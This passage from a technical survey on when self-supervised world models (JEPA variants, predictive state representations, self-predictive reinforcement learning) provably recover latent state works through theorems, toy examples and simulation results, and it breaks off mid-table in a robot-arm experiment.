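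In their experiment, the policy mixed state feedback with noise in varying proportions, keeping the spread of the actions constant. Without noise, the models were accurate on the policy's own actions but made large errors on others, and the separate contributions of state and action could not be recovered. More noise reduced these errors and made the two contributions easier to recover. A planner then used each model to choose among 210 action sequences. The distance between the final state and the goal fell sharply as the noise increased, and almost vanished at the highest noise levels. The representation error stayed low throughout, so a probe on the encoder would not have revealed the problem.

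System identification, the estimation of a dynamical system's equations from recorded inputs and outputs, has a related requirement. The inputs must be persistently exciting, which means, roughly, varied enough over time that no fixed linear relation holds among successive inputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that the classical theory assumes direct access to the state's coordinates, whereas a world model also has to find those coordinates. Recordings of skilled operators are probably a risky source of data for world models, because an expert tends to do the same thing in the same situation.

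The theorem doesn't determine the rotation Q. If R has distinct eigenvalues, we can find its eigenvectors in the learned coordinates and use them as axes. But these axes match the individual joints only if the predictable parts of the joints' movements are uncorrelated, which we can't confirm from the data.

### Separating variables by varying the actions

Actions can sometimes remove the rotation ambiguity too. *I Act Therefore I Am* proves that a suitable action-conditioned JEPA recovers each latent variable separately, up to reordering and an invertible function of each one. In its model, each variable at the next step depends on some of the variables at the previous step, the action, and its own independent noise, so the variables at the next step are independent given the previous state and the action.

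The proof follows the one for nonlinear ICA with auxiliary variables. The action is the auxiliary variable, and the previous state is held fixed. The predictor must treat the learned coordinates as independent. If there are d variables and 2d + 1 actions whose effects on the log densities differ enough, coordinates that mix the variables cannot be independent under every action. The robot must take these different actions in the same state, so a policy like a = 0.3z would fail here as well.

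For Gaussian noise, we can work out what "different enough" means. If variable i has mean fᵢ and variance σᵢ² after a given action, the two derivatives of its log density that enter the condition are

−(zᵢ − fᵢ)/σᵢ² and −1/σᵢ².

If actions change only the means, the second derivative never changes. If they change only the variances, the first derivative is always the same multiple of the second. Either way, the actions produce at most d independent directions of change, but the theorem requires 2d.

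For a cup and a knife that each move along a line, five actions would be enough: do nothing, push the cup, push the knife, shake the cup, and shake the knife. A push moves the average position, and shaking makes the outcome less certain. Pushes alone would not be enough. If both positions have the same constant noise, the noise looks the same from every angle, and pushing the cup still moves the average of a rotated state, but in a slanted direction. In the worlds Zhang and colleagues study, actions only shift the average, so this theorem cannot remove the rotation left in their result, however varied the actions are.

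There is a complication in how the theorem prevents collapse. The encoder's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is

−E[log p(f(xₜ) | f(xₜ₋₁), aₜ₋₁)] − λH(f(xₜ)),

where H is the entropy. The theorem assumes λ > 1. The proof considers solutions that reach a certain lower bound on this loss, and for λ > 1 their outputs must be uniform and therefore independent of one another. Since each output is a function of one true variable, the true variables must also be independent at any given time. Variables that influence one another usually are not, and in that case no encoder reaches the bound and the proof has nothing to say. At λ = 1 the outputs no longer have to be uniform, and the remaining steps still work.

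The experiments fit this reading. The practical method, A-JEPA, replaces the entropy with a contrastive term and weights the prediction term by α and the contrastive term by 1 − α. This corresponds only roughly to λ = (1 − α)/α, because the contrastive term approximates the entropy. Recovery was best near α = 0.51 (λ ≈ 0.96) and poor below α = 0.5, which is the range the theorem covers.

These tests report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between the true variables and their matched learned coordinates. Two variables mixed by a 45-degree rotation would score about 0.71. In simulations with five latent variables, A-JEPA's score rose from 0.857 with five different actions to 0.959 with fifty. The theorem requires eleven actions, so its condition again does not seem to be a sharp boundary. Scores fell when actions changed only the means or only the variances, as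 the Gaussian calculation suggests.

A-JEPA also scored higher than two other JEPAs in four simulated control environments with image observations. In one of them, where a robot arm moves a cube, a nonlinear decoder could read the state from a competitor's representation with an R² of 0.989, but the competitor's MCC was only 0.485, so its representation contained the state variables but mixed them together. It is less clear that the theorem explains A-JEPA's advantage in these environments, because nothing in them obviously makes the noise depend on the action. A-JEPA also differs from its competitors in its contrastive term and in its predictor, which lets each coordinate depend only on itself and the coordinates before it, and either difference could have helped.

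Recovery of this kind is not always more useful than recovery up to a rotation. Each learned number may be a nonlinear function of its variable, which can distort distances, so a planner that minimizes the distance to a goal loses the guarantee it had under a rotation.

### Separating variables by what they affect

DSReg, the method of Zheng and colleagues, starts from an encoder that has already reached h(z) = Qz, then removes the rotation Q while keeping the scale. No test of a Gaussian representation's distribution can find the right axes, so DSReg uses how the pixels, or other observed quantities, depend on the learned coordinates.

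The footprint of a latent variable is the set of observed quantities that it affects. The main assumption is that no two variables have the same footprint, although footprints may overlap or lie inside one another. In a small example from the paper, two latent variables produce two observed quantities:

x₁ = z₁ + sin z₂,  x₂ = z₂ + sin z₂.

z₁ affects only x₁, while z₂ affects both x₁ and x₂, so there are three dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each new coordinate affects both x₁ and x₂, so there are four. DSReg chooses the rotation with the fewest dependencies, which here recovers the true variables up to order and sign.

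A second assumption excludes cancellations. If we make the example linear, with x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂, the true variables still have three dependencies. The rotated coordinates (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2 also have three, because x₁ depends only on the first, so the rule doesn't distinguish the two descriptions. In the version with sines, the effect of z₂ on x₁ changes from state to state while the effect of z₁ does not, so no fixed rotation can make them cancel.

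Under these assumptions, the count works for any number of variables. Any rotation of the true variables has an invertible matrix, so each new coordinate can be paired with a different true variable that it contains. Without cancellations, a coordinate's footprint is the union of the footprints of all the variables it contains, so it is at least as large as its partner's. The total therefore can't fall below the true total. If a rotation that mixes variables tied with the true total, each mixed coordinate could contain only variables whose footprints fit inside its partner's. Among the variables involved in mixing, at least one has a footprint that contains no smaller footprint from that group. The coordinate paired with that variable also contains another variable, whose footprint would have to fit inside the first variable's and therefore equal it, which the assumptions rule out.

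DSReg estimates the dependencies by fitting local linear regressions from the whitened representation to the observations around a sample of points. It then searches for the rotation that minimizes the average absolute size of the coefficients, a smoother substitute for counting the nonzero ones. It needs no decoder, works on already trained encoders, and leaves the accuracy of linear probes unchanged.

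The distinct-footprint assumption may be hard to satisfy when objects move. A pixel belongs to a variable's footprint if the variable affects it in some range of states, however small. If a cup and a knife can both go anywhere on a table, they affect nearly the same pixels over time, and so do the horizontal and vertical positions of a single cup. The practical objective may still separate the cup from the knife, because it adds up the effects at each sampled state and the two objects cover different pixels at any one moment, but the theorem about counting does not cover that case.

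Zheng and colleagues designed their main image tests so that footprints differ. In one, each of eight variables sets the brightness of its own part of the picture, and in the other, each moves one object along its own lane. The rotation raised the encoders' MCC scores from 0.625 to 0.958 in the first test and from 0.591 to 0.961 in the second. These final scores matched those of the best rotation the researchers could find using the true labels. Methods that used only the distribution of the representation, such as linear ICA, left the variables nearly as mixed as before. When two variables had identical footprints in a synthetic test, DSReg recovered the plane they span but could not separate them, as the theory predicts.

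The paper also includes environments in which objects share a workspace, such as one where an agent pushes a T-shaped block. For these, the team skipped encoder training, applied a random rotation to the true state and fitted DSReg to rendered frames. The result helped in all six tasks tested, each of which restricted a planner, editor or monitor to a few coordinates at a time. This suggests that DSReg can be useful where its theorem may not apply, although an exactly rotated state is an easier starting point than a trained encoder.

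### Separating what stays the same from what changes

Some applications don't require recovering each variable separately. A robot that pushes a cube should act the same way when the camera shifts or the lights dim, so it may be enough to separate the state of the task from the viewing conditions. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that matched pairs of observations can make this separation possible. The two observations in a pair share an invariant block of variables, z_H, and may differ in a varying block, z_L. The method uses these pairs in addition to the ones used for prediction.

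Their proof also starts from h(z) = Qz, which prediction and whitening provide in a Gaussian world. The designer reserves some outputs for the invariant block, and we can write them as

r_H = A₁₁z_H + A₁₂z_L.

Both members of a matched pair have the same z_H, so r_H differs between them by A₁₂Δ, where Δ is the change in z_L. Training requires r_H to agree across every pair, so A₁₂Δ = 0 for every Δ that occurs. If these changes span the space of z_L, A₁₂ must be zero. Because Q is orthogonal and the block sizes match, the other outputs cannot depend on z_H either. The encoder recovers the two blocks separately, up to a rotation within each.

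A single pair doesn't have to change every factor, so one set of pairs could change only the camera and another only the lighting. The proof fails if the two always change together. Suppose the state is (c, u, v), where c describes the task, and every matched pair changes the viewpoint u and the brightness v by the same amount. Then c and u − v both stay constant within each pair, and an encoder with one invariant output could output either of them, or a mixture.

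Weak variation is a problem here for the same reason weak exploration is in the controlled world. Let ε be the average squared disagreement of r_H within pairs, and let μ be the smallest average squared change of z_L in any direction. Then the size of A₁₂ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most √(ε/μ). With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 when μ = 1 and 1 when μ = 0.01. A bound of 1 would allow an invariant output to consist entirely of a varying factor.

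Hua and colleagues tested the mechanism on a simulated Gaussian system. All methods used the same frozen encoder, from which linear regression recovered the whole state with an R² of 0.998, and differed only in how they divided the state into blocks. The size of A₁₂, which is smaller when the division is closer to correct, was 0.003 with the correct pairs, 1.06 with randomly shuffled pairs and 0.33 for a LeJEPA baseline without pairs. The baseline came much closer to the correct division than the shuffled control did, although prediction alone does not favour that division. Some other feature of the simulation or the recovery step may have favoured it, so the shuffled pairs are the more informative comparison.

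They also trained robot policies in simulation, using pairs that matched only approximately. When the camera moved, a policy that received only the invariant block pushed the cube to within 10 cm of its goal in 71.5% of trials. A policy built on LeJEPA features succeeded in 25.0%, and one built on R3M, an existing visual encoder for robots, in 48.0%. But a policy that received both blocks did at least as well, with 75.3%, so the improvement can't come only from hiding the varying block. Training on matched pairs may have produced better features overall.

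Which variables are invariant depends on the pairs, and therefore on the task. Camera angle is a nuisance variable for a robot that pushes cubes, but a system that estimates viewpoints needs to recover it.

### The four results compared

| Result | Added assumption | What excludes the alternatives | Remaining ambiguity | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All directions of the state are similarly predictable, and actions vary within each state | Nonlinear functions are harder to predict, and every direction of action shows its effect | One rotation or reflection, shared by the state and its dynamics | In simulated two-dimensional worlds, errors on new actions fell as exploration noise rose |
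| *I Act Therefore I Am* | 2d + 1 actions change the transitions in sufficiently different ways | A mixture can't keep its coordinates independent under every action | Order, and an invertible function of each variable | MCC rose from 0.857 with five actions to 0.959 with fifty |
| Zheng and colleagues | The state is already known up to a rotation, footprints differ, and effects don't cancel | Mixing variables adds dependencies | Order and sign | MCC rose from about 0.6 to 0.96 for encoders trained on images |
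| Hua and colleagues | Matched pairs change every direction of the varying block, and the block sizes are known | The invariant outputs must agree within each pair | A separate rotation within each block | Leakage into the invariant block was 0.003, compared with 1.06 for shuffled pairs |

Some of these results can be combined. In a controlled Gaussian world with both margins positive, training recovers Qz and the dynamics QAQᵀ and QB. If the footprints also differ, DSReg finds a rotation that turns Q into P, a matrix that only reorders the variables and may flip their signs. Applying the same rotation to the predictor turns its matrices into PAPᵀ and PB. Each row of PB then shows how the actions drive one real variable, and each entry of PAPᵀ shows how one real variable affects another at the next step. The two models of the decaying quantities left these effects between variables undetermined.

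## Proofs about partial states: what the prediction targets can distinguish

The theorems so far are about recovering the variables that generated the data. An older approach defines the state as whatever the predictions require. Two situations then count as the same state if no permitted test can tell them apart.

This choice removes some of the ambiguity. The two linear models of the decaying quantities described the same moment as (1, 2) and (3, 2). If we instead describe it by the current sensor reading and the next one, both models give (3, 1.9). In both models, each new reading is 1.4 times the last one minus 0.45 times the one before it, so the pair also changes the same way in both. The pair still doesn't show whether one hidden quantity influences the other.

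### States made of predictions

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) develops this idea for systems with actions and randomness. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if we take those actions. A predictive state representation (PSR) is a list of such predictions from which we can compute the prediction for every other test.

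Their example is a system that moves along a line of five positions. The action "float" moves it one step left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the step would go past either end. The action "reset" returns it to the rightmost position. The observation is 1 if the system was already in the rightmost position at a reset, and 0 otherwise. The table compares two descriptions of the system after a reset and some number of floats. The first is the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden position given all past actions and observations. The second is a pair of predictions, shown in the last two columns.

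| Floats since the reset | Belief state, from left to right | Chance of a 1 if we reset now | Chance of a 1 if we float once and then reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | (0, 0.125, 0.125, 0.375, 0.375) | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The pair of predictions is different after each number of floats, so it determines that number and therefore every other prediction. The first prediction alone is not enough, because it is 0.5 after both one float and two.

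Updating this pair takes a nonlinear rule. Littman and colleagues focus on linear PSRs, in which every prediction is a fixed weighted sum of the listed ones. They prove that a linear PSR never needs more tests than the smallest hidden-state model has states, and their procedure finds five tests for the five positions. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) arranges all predictions in a matrix with a row for each history and a column for each test. If the matrix has rank k, any k linearly independent columns can serve as the state. Switching to another such set of tests multiplies the state by an invertible matrix, so the state is again determined only up to an invertible linear map until the designer fixes the coordinates by choosing the tests.

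### The coarsest state that predicts everything

We can also define the state without choosing any tests. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) group histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and call these groups causal states. "Causal" here means only that one state regularly leads to another. Their theory has no actions, but we can apply the idea to the line of positions by comparing futures under every sequence of actions. After the first reset, each number of floats corresponds to a different causal state.

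Causal states predict the future as well as the entire history does. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that they are also the simplest states that can do so, meaning those with the lowest entropy. A state that combines histories with different distributions over futures predicts an average of those distributions. The entropy of this average is higher than the average of their entropies, so the state predicts worse. Any other grouping of histories that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore only subdivide them, which never lowers the entropy. If its entropy is also equal, the grouping is the same except for its labels and histories with probability zero.

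This theorem identifies the states only up to an invertible map, since the labels can be anything. It also depends on predicting futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that if two histories give the same predictions for the next L observations and different ones only after that, a state that merges them is simpler and predicts L steps just as well. A model of the five positions that predicts only the next observation could merge the state after one float with the state after two.

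### How far exact prediction can leave the state open

*Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the two earlier ones led by a Zhang) quantifies what the targets leave undetermined. In its theory, a query is a possible measurement of the system, and a state is the list of answers to all queries in a chosen set. The distance between two states is the largest difference between their answers to any single query. The encoder receives the answers to some queries, and the predictor must give the answers to others, which are the targets.

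If the encoder maps several states to one representation, the predictor has to give the same answers for all of them. Its best possible worst-case error L is half the largest difference between the target answers of any two merged states. Let R be the best possible worst-case error of a decoder that tries to recover the complete state from the representation. The query ambiguity ω(r) is the largest distance between two states whose target answers differ by at most r. Then

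L ≤ R ≤ ω(2L).

The lower bound holds because recovering the complete state to within R is enough to compute the target answers to within R. For the upper bound, merged states have target answers within 2L of one another, so the states are at most ω(2L) apart. A decoder that returns any one of them therefore has error at most ω(2L).

Let the state be a point (z₁, z₂) in the unit square. Each coordinate has one sensor that feeds the encoder and another that can serve as a target, but we train only on the target for z₁. An encoder that outputs only z₁ predicts this target perfectly, so its prediction error L is 0. But it gives (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 1) the same representation, and a decoder can do no better than answer (0.3, 0.5), which is wrong by 1/2 in both cases. The recovery error R is therefore 1/2, between the bounds of 0 and ω(0) = 1. An encoder that outputs both coordinates has R = 0,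 but its prediction error is also 0, so prediction error does not distinguish the two encoders.

A target that barely depends on z₂ helps only if the predictions are very accurate. Suppose we add the target 0.1z₂. The ambiguity is now ω(r) = 10r, up to a maximum of 1, and the encoder that ignores z₂ has a prediction error of 0.05. Guaranteeing recovery to within 0.1 requires a prediction error of at most 0.005.

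With enough well-chosen targets, accurate prediction implies accurate recovery. Zhang and colleagues assume that it takes about ε^(−d) example states to cover all possible states to within ε, and that queries outside the encoder's input can tell the states apart. They show that some set of m targets then keeps R below a multiple of L plus a term that shrinks like m^(−1/(2d)). Halving this term takes 16 times as many targets when d = 2 and about a million times as many when d = 10. They also construct families of states for which no set of targets that has to work for every encoder can achieve a better rate. In the same families, a single target is enough to keep R below 2L if we can choose it after seeing the encoder.

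"Recovery" here means that some decoder, however complicated, could reconstruct the state. A representation can meet this definition and still mix all the variables together.

In the synthetic tests, the states lay on spheres, on products of circles or in a high-dimensional box. Each sensor responded to one coordinate, so the targets could distinguish all states if and only if they covered every coordinate. For a 32-dimensional sphere, 211 random targets gave at least a 95% chance of full coverage. The box had 16,384 independent coordinates and needed 32,711 of its 32,768 possible targets. Whenever coverage was complete, the recovery error stayed below the theoretical limit, and the median error was 7.5% of that limit. The theorem almost guarantees an error below the limit, so the more useful finding is how loose the limit was. The recovery step also relied on the sensors' true response law,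 which an engineer would not usually know.

The second test used recordings from the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex of four rats, taken over 25 sessions. Nobody knows the true state in such data, so Zhang and colleagues substituted the hidden coordinates of a larger network trained to predict the activity of some neurons from that of others. They then tried to reconstruct these coordinates from a smaller network. Training the smaller network on the same prediction task raised the R² of the reconstruction by about 0.024 over its untrained version. The gain is small, though positive in every animal, and agreement between two networks is only indirect evidence about the state of the animal's brain.

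### When the target depends on the encoder

These results all assume fixed targets. In a JEPA the target comes from the encoder itself, so an encoder that merges two situations also removes the difference between their targets. Whitening prevents complete collapse, but it doesn't specify which differences the representation should keep.

An auxiliary task can specify them. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a JEPA that must also output a chosen function p of the observation, such as the reward. The theorem assumes that every action has a fixed outcome and that both losses reach zero. Suppose the encoder gives two observations o and o′ the same representation.

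1. The auxiliary output is the same for both, so p(o) = p(o′).
2. For any action, the predictor gives the same next representation for both. Since its predictions are exact, the observations that follow o and o′ share a representation too.
3. The first two steps then apply to those observations, and to the ones after them.

So the encoder has to keep o and o′ apart if p differs between them now or would differ after some sequence of actions. Reinforcement-learning researchers call two observations bisimilar if p agrees now and after every sequence of actions.

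Yu and colleagues tested this with pictures of zero to eight objects. Each action adds or removes one object, and the reward is 1 for one particular count and 0 otherwise. If that count is four, pictures of one and two objects both have reward 0, but adding two objects earns a reward only if we start from two. Comparing rewards after such sequences of actions distinguishes all nine counts, although the reward has only two values.

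| Training signal | Representations of 256 pictures |
|---|---|
| Prediction of the next representation only | One compact cluster |
| Reward only | Roughly three coarse groups: 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 objects |
| Both | Nine clusters, one for each count |
| Prediction, with 256 random linear functions of the picture instead of the reward | Separate representations, not organized by count |

The first three rows agree with the theorem, but Yu and colleagues took their plots from the moment in training when the clusters were most compact, which they judged using the true counts. At other times the clusters sometimes spread into large blobs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't require equivalent observations to have the same representation. It also sets no minimum distance between the representations of observations that differ, so two counts could have distinct representations that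 are almost identical.

With the reward as the auxiliary task, a decoder could not recover the objects' shapes, colours or positions. The theorem doesn't explain why any of this information is missing, but the environment explains the missing positions. The objects jump to random places at every step, so an encoder that kept their positions could not predict its own next output exactly. Shape and colour stay the same throughout an episode, so an encoder could have kept them without increasing either loss. With the random functions as the auxiliary task, the decoder recovered the positions and some of the shape and colour. The two losses conflict in that case, because the auxiliary task depends on the positions and they can't be predicted. Training therefore reaches a compromise between the losses, which the theorem doesn't cover.

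Much the same argument applies to language models. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to predict the next token and a second network to predict the transformer's next hidden state from its current hidden state and the next token. If both predictions are exact, we can compute the probability of any continuation from one hidden state by reading off the next-token probabilities, updating the state for each possible token, and repeating. The hidden state therefore contains everything in the past that matters for the future. Teoh and colleagues call any such summary a belief state, using the term more broadly than for a list of probabilities for hidden positions.

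Next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can use all the earlier tokens for each prediction. Trained on the line of positions, it could have the same hidden state after one float and after two, since a reset would produce a 1 with probability 0.5 in both cases. It could then count the floats again at the next step. Predicting the next hidden state rules out sharing a hidden state in this way, because after another float, the same state would have to give both 0.5 and 0.375 as the probability that a reset produces a 1. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the summary is short, though, since a hidden state that stored the entire history would also satisfy it.

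### Self-prediction without an auxiliary task

Some reinforcement-learning methods train a representation only to predict its own future, but the representation doesn't collapse. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain why for linear encoders and predictors in a world with finitely many states. In their setting, training uses a stop-gradient, and the predictor is always the best one for the current encoder.

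The errors of a best linear predictor are uncorrelated with its inputs, which here are the encoder's outputs. Each output can be written as a vector of its values in all the states. The encoder's update is built from the errors, so it moves each vector at right angles to all the vectors, including itself. With very small steps, the vectors' lengths and the angles between them never change, so outputs that start out different can't become the same. In simulations, the outputs began to align when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor.

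If every transition is as likely as its reverse and training starts from perpendicular outputs of equal length, the encoder also tends towards the eigenvectors of the transition matrix with the largest absolute eigenvalues. These resemble the slow features behind the LeJEPA theorem, but they can also include quantities that reliably alternate, since those are predictable too. An encoder with k outputs can represent at most k of these eigenvectors and may merge states that those k don't distinguish.

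One of the k outputs can be wasted on a constant function, which always has an eigenvalue of 1 because it is perfectly predictable. Tang and colleagues give an example with two states and a single output, where the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.8. Training that starts near the second eigenvector never reaches the first. They present this as a failure to find the best solution, but the first eigenvector is constant, so only the second distinguishes the two states.

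Ni and colleagues compared several such definitions of state in a 2024 paper on self-predictive reinforcement learning. A self-predictive abstraction must predict the reward and its own next value. An observation-predictive abstraction must predict the reward and the next observation, which is stricter. In the counting environment, the number of objects is a self-predictive abstraction but not an observation-predictive one, because it leaves out the colour and shape that the next picture will show.

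### What augmentations remove

Encoders for still images often learn from pairs of images made by altering one photograph, for example by cropping or recolouring it. These alterations are called augmentations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2021 that an encoder trained on such pairs can separate content, the latent variables that both images share, from style, the latent variables that the augmentations change.

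Suppose the encoder's outputs agree exactly on every pair, and every style variable has some chance of changing. Then the output can't depend on the style, so it is a function of the content alone. The encoder can't discard any content either, because it must spread its outputs as evenly as possible and has exactly as many output dimensions as there are content variables. It therefore recovers the content as a block, up to an invertible map. The result holds even when the style depends on the content, as a fruit's colour depends on its species.

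The choice of augmentations thus determines what the state can contain. If recolouring is one of them, the encoder can't use colour to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one. Hua and colleagues' matched pairs work on the same principle, but their method keeps the varying factors in separate outputs. The theorem also requires exact agreement within pairs, which a trade-off with another loss can prevent. In Xu's finite worlds, for example, the encoder could lower the total loss by keeping a nuisance variable, because of the Gaussian penalty.

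### Is a merged state a failure?

Losing information that the prediction targets don't test is often a problem for someone who wants a model of the world. If the encoder discards the second coordinate of the unit square, no network trained on top of the frozen encoder can recover it. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) describes a practical case in which two rooms will always look the same but only one contains a reward. A state that predicts only observations merges the rooms, so a planner that uses this state can't choose the one with the reward.

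A learner may fail to recover a law because of the available experiments rather than its model. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a spring-like force that grows with distance, scaled so that the two are equal at radius 1. An object in a circular orbit at that radius moves in exactly the same way under both laws, so we couldn't determine which one is true even from an endless, noise-free recording. An object released from rest at radius 2, however, accelerates inward at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring. For a broad class of possible worlds, Yuan and Liu prove that a learner can recover the law to any accuracy exactly when, for each pair of different laws, some permitted experiment separates them.

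The opposing view is that a complete state is defined only once someone has chosen which questions matter. Zhang and colleagues build this into their definition, and *What Is a Macrostate?* similarly describes causal states as the coarsest division that still gives the best predictions of the chosen observables. By this standard, the counting model correctly discarded the objects' old positions, because they do not affect any later count or reward.

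Much of the disagreement depends on which questions the model will face. If a designer can list them in advance and the targets distinguish everything they depend on, merging states that differ only in other ways does no harm. This defence is weaker for a general-purpose world model, whose users will ask about things its designers never considered. Leaving out a needed variable is also worse than keeping an unneeded one, since a later network can learn to ignore the extra variable but can't reconstruct the missing one. That is a reason to choose targets somewhat richer than the known tasks require. But richer targets can have drawbacks too. In the counting environment, the random functions made the representation encode positions again, and it was no longer organized by count.

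## Simulations that test the theorems' assumptions

A simulation can test an identifiability theorem directly, because the experimenter chooses the latent variables and can compare them with what the encoder learns. Klindt and colleagues ran many tests of their theorem that LeJEPA recovers the state of a Gaussian world up to a rotation or reflection. They started with worlds that satisfy every assumption, then broke some assumptions one at a time in small simulations and several at once with the robot arm.

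### From 2 to 4,096 latent variables

In the scaling test, the N latent variables are standard Gaussians, and each has a correlation of 0.95 with its counterpart in the positive pair. The observation map is a RealNVP, a network of invertible layers that rescale and shift some variables by amounts that depend on the others. The encoder has the architecture of the inverse network but has to learn the weights. Since the encoder can represent the inverse of the observation map, any failure must come from the objective or the training. Training uses fresh samples at every step.

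The test compares SIGReg, VICReg and a version of InfoNCE that measures the similarity of two representations by exp(−‖difference‖²). The table gives the R² of a linear regression from the representation to the latent variables. The second column gives the R² of the same regression from the raw observations, as a baseline without a learned encoder.

| Latent variables | Raw observations | SIGReg | VICReg | InfoNCE |
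|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.781 | 0.999998 | 0.999996 | 0.951 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 |
| 128 | 0.739 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.567 |
| 2,048 | 0.768 | 0.9990 | 0.9991 | 0.727 |
| 4,096, batches of 256 | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.727 |
| 4,096, batches of 1,024 | 0.768 | 0.9994 | Not tested | Not tested |

With 64 or more variables, InfoNCE does worse than the raw observations. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to the fixed width of the similarity function, which they say makes the similarities of positive and unrelated pairs both round to zero. However, the loss was already zero with 32 or more variables, which suggests that the positive pairs had become too easy to pick out. With 64 variables, the average squared distance between true states is about 6 in a positive pair and 128 in an unrelated pair. An encoder can then tell positive pairs from unrelated ones without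 undoing the nonlinear map, and training stops improving it once the loss is zero. Neither explanation accounts for the scores of 0.89 to 0.95 with two to eight variables, where the loss was well above zero.

SIGReg failed at 4,096 variables because of poor estimation. If the state were unidentifiable, an encoder could reach the best possible loss and still have a low R². The failed encoders had an alignment loss of 0.27, while those trained with larger batches in the same world reached 0.049. The failed encoders were therefore far from optimal, and the theorem does not apply to them. A larger batch helped because it gives SIGReg a better estimate of the distribution, but testing four times as many directions made no difference.

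The near-perfect scores depend partly on the matched encoder. With eight latent variables, an ordinary four-layer network reached an R² of 0.987, compared with 0.99999 for the matched encoder. The size of the evaluation set also matters. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) warns that another common score, the mean correlation coefficient, becomes unreliable with fewer than ten samples per dimension, and recommends reporting the score of a random encoder. The largest tests here used eight samples per latent variable. If the regression was fitted and scored on the same samples, even a random representation would get an R² of about 0.125. That is too small to cast doubt on a score of 0.999, but it would slightly inflate the scores of the failed runs.

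### What the training loss reveals

A search over 63 settings in two dimensions varied the correlation ρ and the weights on SIGReg (λ) and alignment (1 − λ). At λ = 0.5 the representation was Gaussian but R² was close to zero, and below λ = 10⁻⁴ the Gaussian constraint was too weak. The best runs, with R² above 0.97, had λ between 0.001 and 0.005 and ρ of 0.9 or 0.95.

The runs at λ = 0.5 had almost perfect whitening but the largest recovery errors. Excess alignment loss predicted errors much better than imperfect whitening did. The theoretical bound on the error held in nearly all runs, and Klindt and colleagues attribute the few violations to sampling noise. Using SIGReg as a diagnostic requires care because its value doesn't fall to zero at the optimum. It was about 1.04 for true Gaussian samples and between 1.8 and 2.0 in successful runs with 16 or more variables.

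The alignment loss is harder to interpret outside a simulation because its minimum depends on ρ, which the experimenter sets here but would not know for a real video.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

Klindt and colleagues tested non-Gaussian latent variables using densities proportional to exp(−|z|^α), with α from 1/8 to 32. The distribution is Laplace at α = 1 and Gaussian at α = 2, and it approaches uniform as α grows. R² peaked at α = 2 for all three methods and all four observation maps, consistent with the converse theorem. VICReg's R² dropped sharply when the tails were heavier than a Gaussian's, while SIGReg and InfoNCE kept a high R² over a wide range of α.

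The converse is about exact linear recovery, so a wide plateau doesn't contradict it. If an encoder turns a uniform variable into a Gaussian one and keeps its values in order, the mapping is nonlinear, most strongly near the ends, but a linear regression still recovers the variable with an R² of 3/π, or about 0.955. R² can therefore stay high even when the encoder smoothly distorts each variable.

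The next test changed the number of outputs, M, in a world with eight latent variables.

| Outputs M | R² for the eight latent variables | M/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.491 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.740 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.987 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.989 | – |
| 64 | 0.977 | – |

An encoder with too few outputs keeps only part of the state, as the theory predicts. If it has too many, what happens to the extra outputs depends on the simulated world. In this one, they mostly collapsed. When the observation map was the two-dimensional spiral, they encoded nonlinear functions of the state, although a linear regression could still recover the state itself.

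Klindt and colleagues suggest finding the true number of latent variables from the participation ratio of the M outputs, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. The ratio is M if all directions have equal variance, and 8 if only eight directions have any variance and they share it equally. In both worlds it equalled M until M exceeded the true number. The method works only if training violates the whitening constraint, since exact whitening would make the ratio equal M for every M. A stronger regularizer or a more flexible encoder might therefore keep the ratio close to M even when M exceeds the true number.

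Adding a predictor barely changed R², which was 0.989 without one, 0.988 with a neural network, and 0.987 with a linear predictor. If the encoder outputs Qz, where Q is any rotation, the best linear predictor multiplies every coordinate by ρ. The learned matrix came within 0.011 of this solution from a random start. Klindt and colleagues have no proof for either predictor, but the Hermite argument applies to both.

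### One robot arm, two sources of data

The Reacher experiment replaces the artificial observation maps with a renderer. Klindt and colleagues trained the same two-output convolutional encoder on 100,000 pairs of arm images. The pairs of joint angles came from the theorem's Gaussian world in one condition, and from 10,000 episodes of a trained policy moving the arm towards targets in the other. The team rendered all the images the same way, with the target in a fixed position, so only the distribution of poses differed.

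With Gaussian pairs, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. The theorem covers every ρ between 0 and 1, so the low scores reflect imperfect training. One likely reason is that the loss penalizes nonlinearity less when ρ is low. A purely quadratic output raises the loss above its minimum by a fraction ρ, which is 30% at ρ = 0.3 and 99% at ρ = 0.99.

The policy data gave much worse results. The table shows some of the seven time gaps between the two images of a pair.

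| Frames apart | Correlation of shoulder and wrist with their partners | R², angles to representation | R², representation to shoulder | R², representation to wrist |
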